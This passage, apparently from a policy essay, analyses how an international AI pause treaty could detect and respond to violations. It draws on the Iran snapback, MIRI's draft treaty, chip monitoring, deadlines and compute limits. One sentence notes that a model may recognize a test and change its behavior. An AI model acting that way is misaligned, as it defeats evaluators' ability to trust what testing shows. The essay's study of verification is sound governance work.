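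Britain, France and Germany made their complaint on 28 August 2025. They offered to delay the sanctions if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four of the nine votes it needed. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed on 26 September, and the sanctions returned at the end of the next day, New York time.

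Snapback therefore worked on schedule, about a year before the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Council. However, the 30 days began only when a government chose to complain, and the Europeans did so 73 months after Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in July 2019. They may have acted then because the clause was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

The results were also disappointing. Iran, Russia and China rejected the sanctions as invalid, and inspectors still could not check Iran's highly enriched uranium. An automatic penalty cannot force the accused state to admit inspectors, even though it can overcome a veto.

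Negotiators of an AI agreement should also settle whether a country that leaves the agreement keeps the right to complain. The United States tried to trigger the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran in August 2020, and most of the Security Council ignored the attempt because the United States had already left the nuclear deal.

### What inspectors could count

Before setting deadlines, negotiators have to decide what would count as a breach. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that the IAEA's methods transfer poorly to AI because its authority rests on physical measurement. Inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but an AI capability has no physical material to measure. A test can show that a model has a capability, but a poor result does not prove that the model lacks it. The model may also recognize the test and change its behavior.

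Rost adds that nuclear inspectors do not have to be as capable as what they inspect, but people testing an advanced model might need abilities close to the model's own to recognize what it can do.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) finds the nuclear model more useful because training the most advanced models takes enormous numbers of expensive chips. Many steps in making those chips involve only one to three companies worldwide, while each kind of sensitive nuclear equipment on the international control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield concedes that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms sharply reduced the computation needed, and algorithms have improved quickly since then.

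Rost's objection is strong against an agreement that prohibits a capability, but much weaker against one that limits chips and training runs. Chips are more like centrifuges than plutonium, because inspectors can count them but can't tell from the count what the owner made with them. An agreement could therefore base its automatic consequences on facts that are easy to check, such as whether a party declared its chips, kept the meters running and admitted inspectors. Experts could argue separately about dangerous capabilities without stopping those consequences.

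### How likely a violation must be

Suppose that acting against an innocent party costs F and failing to act against a real violator costs M. If the probability of a violation is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and not acting has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is the cheaper choice when:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a missed violation is nine times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is:

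1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 10%

This threshold is uncomfortably low, because nine out of ten parties accused at exactly that level would be innocent. But the threshold depends on the response. In the following example, the loss from a missed violation is always 9, and the values for the other losses are invented.

| Response | Cost if the accused party is innocent | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Idle the disputed chips for a month | 0.1 | 1.1% |
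| Resume AI development | 1 | 10% |
| Bomb the data center | 9 | 50% |

The rule assumes that the response would prevent all the harm. If resuming development prevented only half of it, the harm averted would be 4.5, and the threshold would rise to 18%. Idling chips for a month might prevent little harm unless investigators used the month to find out what had happened, so 1.1% is probably too low for most cases.

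Inspectors would also have to turn an alarm into a probability. Suppose they monitor 1,000 data centers, of which 10 are cheating, and an automatic check flags nine of the 10 cheats along with 5% of the honest sites:

9 ÷ (9 + 49.5) = about 15%

That is enough to justify a response with a 10% threshold, although about 50 of the flagged sites are innocent. Now suppose inspectors run a second, independent check with the same accuracy on the flagged sites. About 8.1 cheats and 2.5 honest sites would fail both checks:

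8.1 ÷ (8.1 + 2.5) = about 76%

An easy second check would therefore be very valuable before anyone took a drastic step. The two checks must be independent, because the second would add little if both relied on the same broken power meter.

Governments are unlikely to agree on how large these harms would be. A government that fears human extinction would assign M an enormous value and act on slight suspicion, while one that sees AI mainly as an industry would want much stronger proof. Before a dispute arises, when neither government knows whether it will be the accuser or the accused, they could negotiate which events would trigger which responses.

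### Deadlines that turn silence into a breach

The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that would give an accused party 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). The team chose five days, half of the Chemical Weapons Convention's 10, because digital developments spread quickly, but thinks even that may be too long.

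If the treaty's Executive Council called for a challenge inspection, the accused party would have to open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from another party could inspect people and vehicles leaving the site. If the Council called for the inspection as soon as the explanation was due, inspectors could arrive six days after the complaint.

The draft sets no deadline for the Council to call an inspection or to rule on a violation. The Council would also have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first two members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own data centers. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the better rule, because an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority stops it.

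The draft's article on disputes sets no automatic penalty for a missed deadline either. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest two ways to deal with a party that will not cooperate. Other parties could presume that it is hiding a substantive violation, as states sometimes do in nuclear cases, or the agreement could make refusal a violation in itself. The second approach is fairer to an honest party, because no one has to claim to know what happened inside the building.

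Deadlines are most useful against a party that would otherwise offer one explanation after another. A six-day wait fits easily within the months Gan's model allows for confirming a finding, but a ruling with no deadline may take longer.

A short deadline could punish an honest party that has suffered a fire or a cyberattack, or whose data center also holds military secrets. The agreement could let such a party offer other evidence, or grant it more time if it shut down the chips in question. An honest party would probably accept a short shutdown more readily than one in the middle of a secret training run, though even an honest party might refuse if the chips were running a hospital system.

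The deadlines would have to get shorter over a long pause, because the catch-up time in Gan's model shrinks. A one-year deadline for detecting and answering cheating seems adequate at the start, but a year into the pause it would be too long. If the follower began to cheat then and inspectors caught it ten months later, the follower would already have overtaken the leader, even though the inspectors had met the deadline.

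### Idling the disputed chips

The accused party gains from delay only while it can continue the disputed work. An agreement could remove that advantage by requiring the party to switch off the disputed chips, leave them in place and let experts examine the records. If the experts found nothing wrong, the party could restart the chips the same day.

Technology could make this quicker. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes hardware that would let authorities shut down large clusters remotely, or that would shut them down automatically when they exceed a limit. The MIRI team mentions chips that need regular approval from several countries to keep working, so any one of those countries could stop them by withholding approval, without anyone entering the building. Neither kind of hardware is ready for use on this scale.

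The cost of a mistake would be moderate. If renting a chip costs two dollars an hour, idling 50,000 of them would cost:

50,000 × 24 hours × $2 = $2.4 million a day

A 39-day investigation, the length in the Chemical Weapons Convention, would cost about $94 million. The accuser could deposit part of that sum and lose it if the experts judged the complaint abusive. This would go further than the convention, under which the Executive Council may consider charging an abusive accuser for the inspection.

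The shutdown could be modeled on snapback, so that the accused party could not veto it. The chips could go idle automatically a few days after a credible complaint unless a majority of members voted to keep them running. They could restart automatically after a fixed period unless members voted to extend the shutdown. Delay would then help neither side, so the accuser would have to produce evidence.

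The main danger is abuse by rivals. A government could file repeated complaints to slow a competitor's most profitable data centers, and the deposit might be a small price for that. Limiting the number of complaints would help. The MIRI draft caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in each country, but a rival that used all 20 to idle chips for 39 days each could still keep two sites idle for most of the year. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement that operates through monitoring equipment. This protects honest parties but gives an accused party's allies a way to delay enforcement.

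Idling would also not affect chips that nobody had found, or a finished model that the violator had already copied elsewhere. Hackers could target equipment that lets a foreign government switch off a data center, or that government could use it in an unrelated conflict.

### Evidence that exists before the dispute

Inspectors in Iran and Syria had to reconstruct work that had ended years earlier, often at sites that the government had cleared. Continuous monitoring of data centers could give inspectors under an AI agreement logs of a cluster's activity from before an accusation. If those logs were tamper-proof, inspectors might answer some questions in hours, and deleting a model would not erase the logs.

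Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to collect evidence:

- security features inside AI chips that record what they do
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs of activity
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

These methods could supply the independent second check in the 1,000-site example. The ones that rely on people are available now, although nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. The technical ones still need research, and until that is done, a violator could probably get around them, according to the paper.

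Whistleblowers could be particularly useful because relatively few people can build the most advanced models. The MIRI team estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. Its draft would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families and treat retaliation against them as a breach.

Opinions differ on how soon monitoring could work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify rules on AI development in data centers within a few years with a serious effort. This estimate assumes that someone builds and installs verification hardware, but it does not depend on speculative technology. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one type of add-on device in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. They warn, however, that most of the methods they survey need years of research.

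In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker used the nuclear record to argue for starting this work early. Baker thought preparation could reduce the difficulty of verifying AI agreements to a level that nuclear arms control had managed. According to Gan, the study also stresses detecting violations quickly and updating rules as technology changes.

These studies explain how to detect a violation in much more detail than how to respond to one. Scher and Thiergart explicitly leave out enforcement. Gan notes that a 1989 American assessment of a nuclear arms treaty separated three tasks: collecting information, judging how much the cheating mattered, and having a response ready in time. Better monitoring could speed up only the first two.

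Monitoring also exposes secrets. The MIRI draft requires inspectors to pass on only relevant information, but it also requires the treaty's technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, so each would see the monitoring data on the other. Gan cites an argument by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that arms control is rare because the openness needed to check compliance can threaten a country's security. A government that had seen Iran's declared sites bombed would have good reason to worry about disclosing where its data centers are.

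Some privacy techniques would let a device confirm that a cluster followed the rules without revealing the model or the data. Investigators would still need a way to examine the records when the device reported a problem. The agreement could have them do this in a building that both sides guard and send out only their answer to the disputed question. Other governments would then have to trust that answer without seeing the evidence.

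### Limits low enough to leave time

An agreement could also give investigators more time by keeping everyone further from the prohibited capability. The MIRI draft prohibits new training runs above 10^24 operations, one-hundredth of the limit in the previous section's 58-day example. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 as a cluster in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

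With each chip delivering the same 4×10^14 useful operations per second as in that example, a hidden cluster of 16 would need a long time to reach the 10^24 limit:

10^24 ÷ (16 × 4×10^14) = about 1.6×10^8 seconds, or five years

Inspectors who needed several months to investigate such a cluster would still be in time. But a violator that could link 100 hidden clusters of that size would need only 18 days. Better algorithms would shorten the time too. The MIRI team estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a single cluster could match the original result in about 67 days after three years of progress, or sooner if the sixfold estimate is right. The draft therefore also bans research that would make training much more efficient.

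Physical limits on how chips communicate could delay a violation at monitored sites. Training across many chips requires them to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. Scher and Thiergart propose connecting groups of chips, for example 128 per group, with links too slow for large-scale training but fast enough to serve users. A violator would then have to rewire the data center before starting large-scale training, which would take time, and inspectors might see the work.

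Low limits have major drawbacks, however. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4×10^24 operations to train, so the draft would prohibit anyone from training another model like it from scratch. The research ban would probably stop some beneficial work along with dangerous work, and inspectors would struggle to detect a few researchers with ordinary computers.

Low limits also would not protect against a country that left the agreement openly and kept its chips, because it could start the 58-day run at once. The MIRI team acknowledges that destroying existing chips and dismantling the chip industry might extend the 58 days to a decade or more. It decided against proposing this because people could then no longer use the AI they already have.

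Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, has raised a similar objection to Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed pause. According to *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, Davidson worries about the chips that would accumulate under the plan. The agreement would keep these chips out of the most dangerous research, but their owners could quickly redirect them if the agreement broke down. Limiting the number of chips would reduce this risk and be easier to enforce.

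### Resuming development, or stopping the violator

If other parties have the right to resume their own development, a violator may gain little from cheating. Using that right requires no vote and no attack on another country. In Gan's model, even a modest chance that cheating will lead the other party to resume is enough to deter it at first. This deterrent works best when the other party is still ahead and can restart quickly.

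To restart quickly, each party would have to keep its staff, chips and plans ready during the pause. Its rivals might reasonably see this as a sign that it intended to cheat. A mistaken restart could also end the agreement, since the accused party would probably restart too. The agreement could instead allow the other parties to advance only as far as they believed the accused party had gone, and require them to stop again if investigators cleared it. However, they could not easily unlearn what they had discovered in the meantime.

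Resuming may also bring back the danger that the agreement was meant to prevent. The MIRI team believes that superintelligence would threaten everyone, whoever built it, so its draft aims to stop the violator instead. On credible evidence of a violation, any party could take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, seizing chips or bombing data centers. The draft describes these as a last resort after measures such as sanctions, except in an emergency. The Executive Council would review each action, but could do so after the attack.

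A party could leave the MIRI agreement only with 12 months' notice, whereas the NPT requires three. During that year it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters. If it later worked on superintelligence, others could still attack it. A government already willing to break the agreement might ignore these terms, as the MIRI team recognizes in discussing North Korea.

Plan A, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July, relies on a different threat. The AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, presents the plan as a recommendation, not a forecast. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* says that if the deal collapsed, its members would destroy the chips they had added since it began. Each side could hold kill switches for the other's chips. The two sides could also build new data centers in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese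 ones in Canada, where a rival could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war.

*Introducing Plan A* describes licensed sites that the other side's auditors could visit. The plan's backers believe monitoring is feasible because about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centers that owners could declare. They expect the monitoring equipment to add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new center.

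But the plan provides little for disputes that fall short of a collapse. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes it for explaining in detail how each country could destroy the other's computing power, but not how they would settle disagreements before doing so. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job in 2031. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until China agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. They have no deadline, and no procedure to follow if they fail to agree.

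One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include, and welcomed better proposals. The author argued that even a "relatively structureless" agreement would improve on the present situation. This is plausible for disputes that can wait, but less convincing when one side suspects a secret training run that could finish in two months, because the leaders might still be arguing when it ended.

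The same critique warns that a country could use the threat of destruction for unrelated reasons. If China depended less on AI than the United States did, for example, it might benefit from destroying both countries' chips. The critique also contrasts AI with nuclear deterrence, where radar can show that missiles are coming. An AI alarm might depend on a panel of experts who disagreed, so a leader could more easily use a weak accusation as an excuse, and the other side would find it harder to know whether the fear was sincere.

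To limit escalation, the MIRI draft has parties agree in advance not to treat a justified Protective Action as aggression. A government whose data center had just been bombed might not keep that promise, particularly if it was innocent. The draft lists the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 among its precedents, but because of those strikes the IAEA lost its record of Iran's most sensitive uranium. Bombing a data center could likewise destroy the records that would have shown whether the accusation was true.
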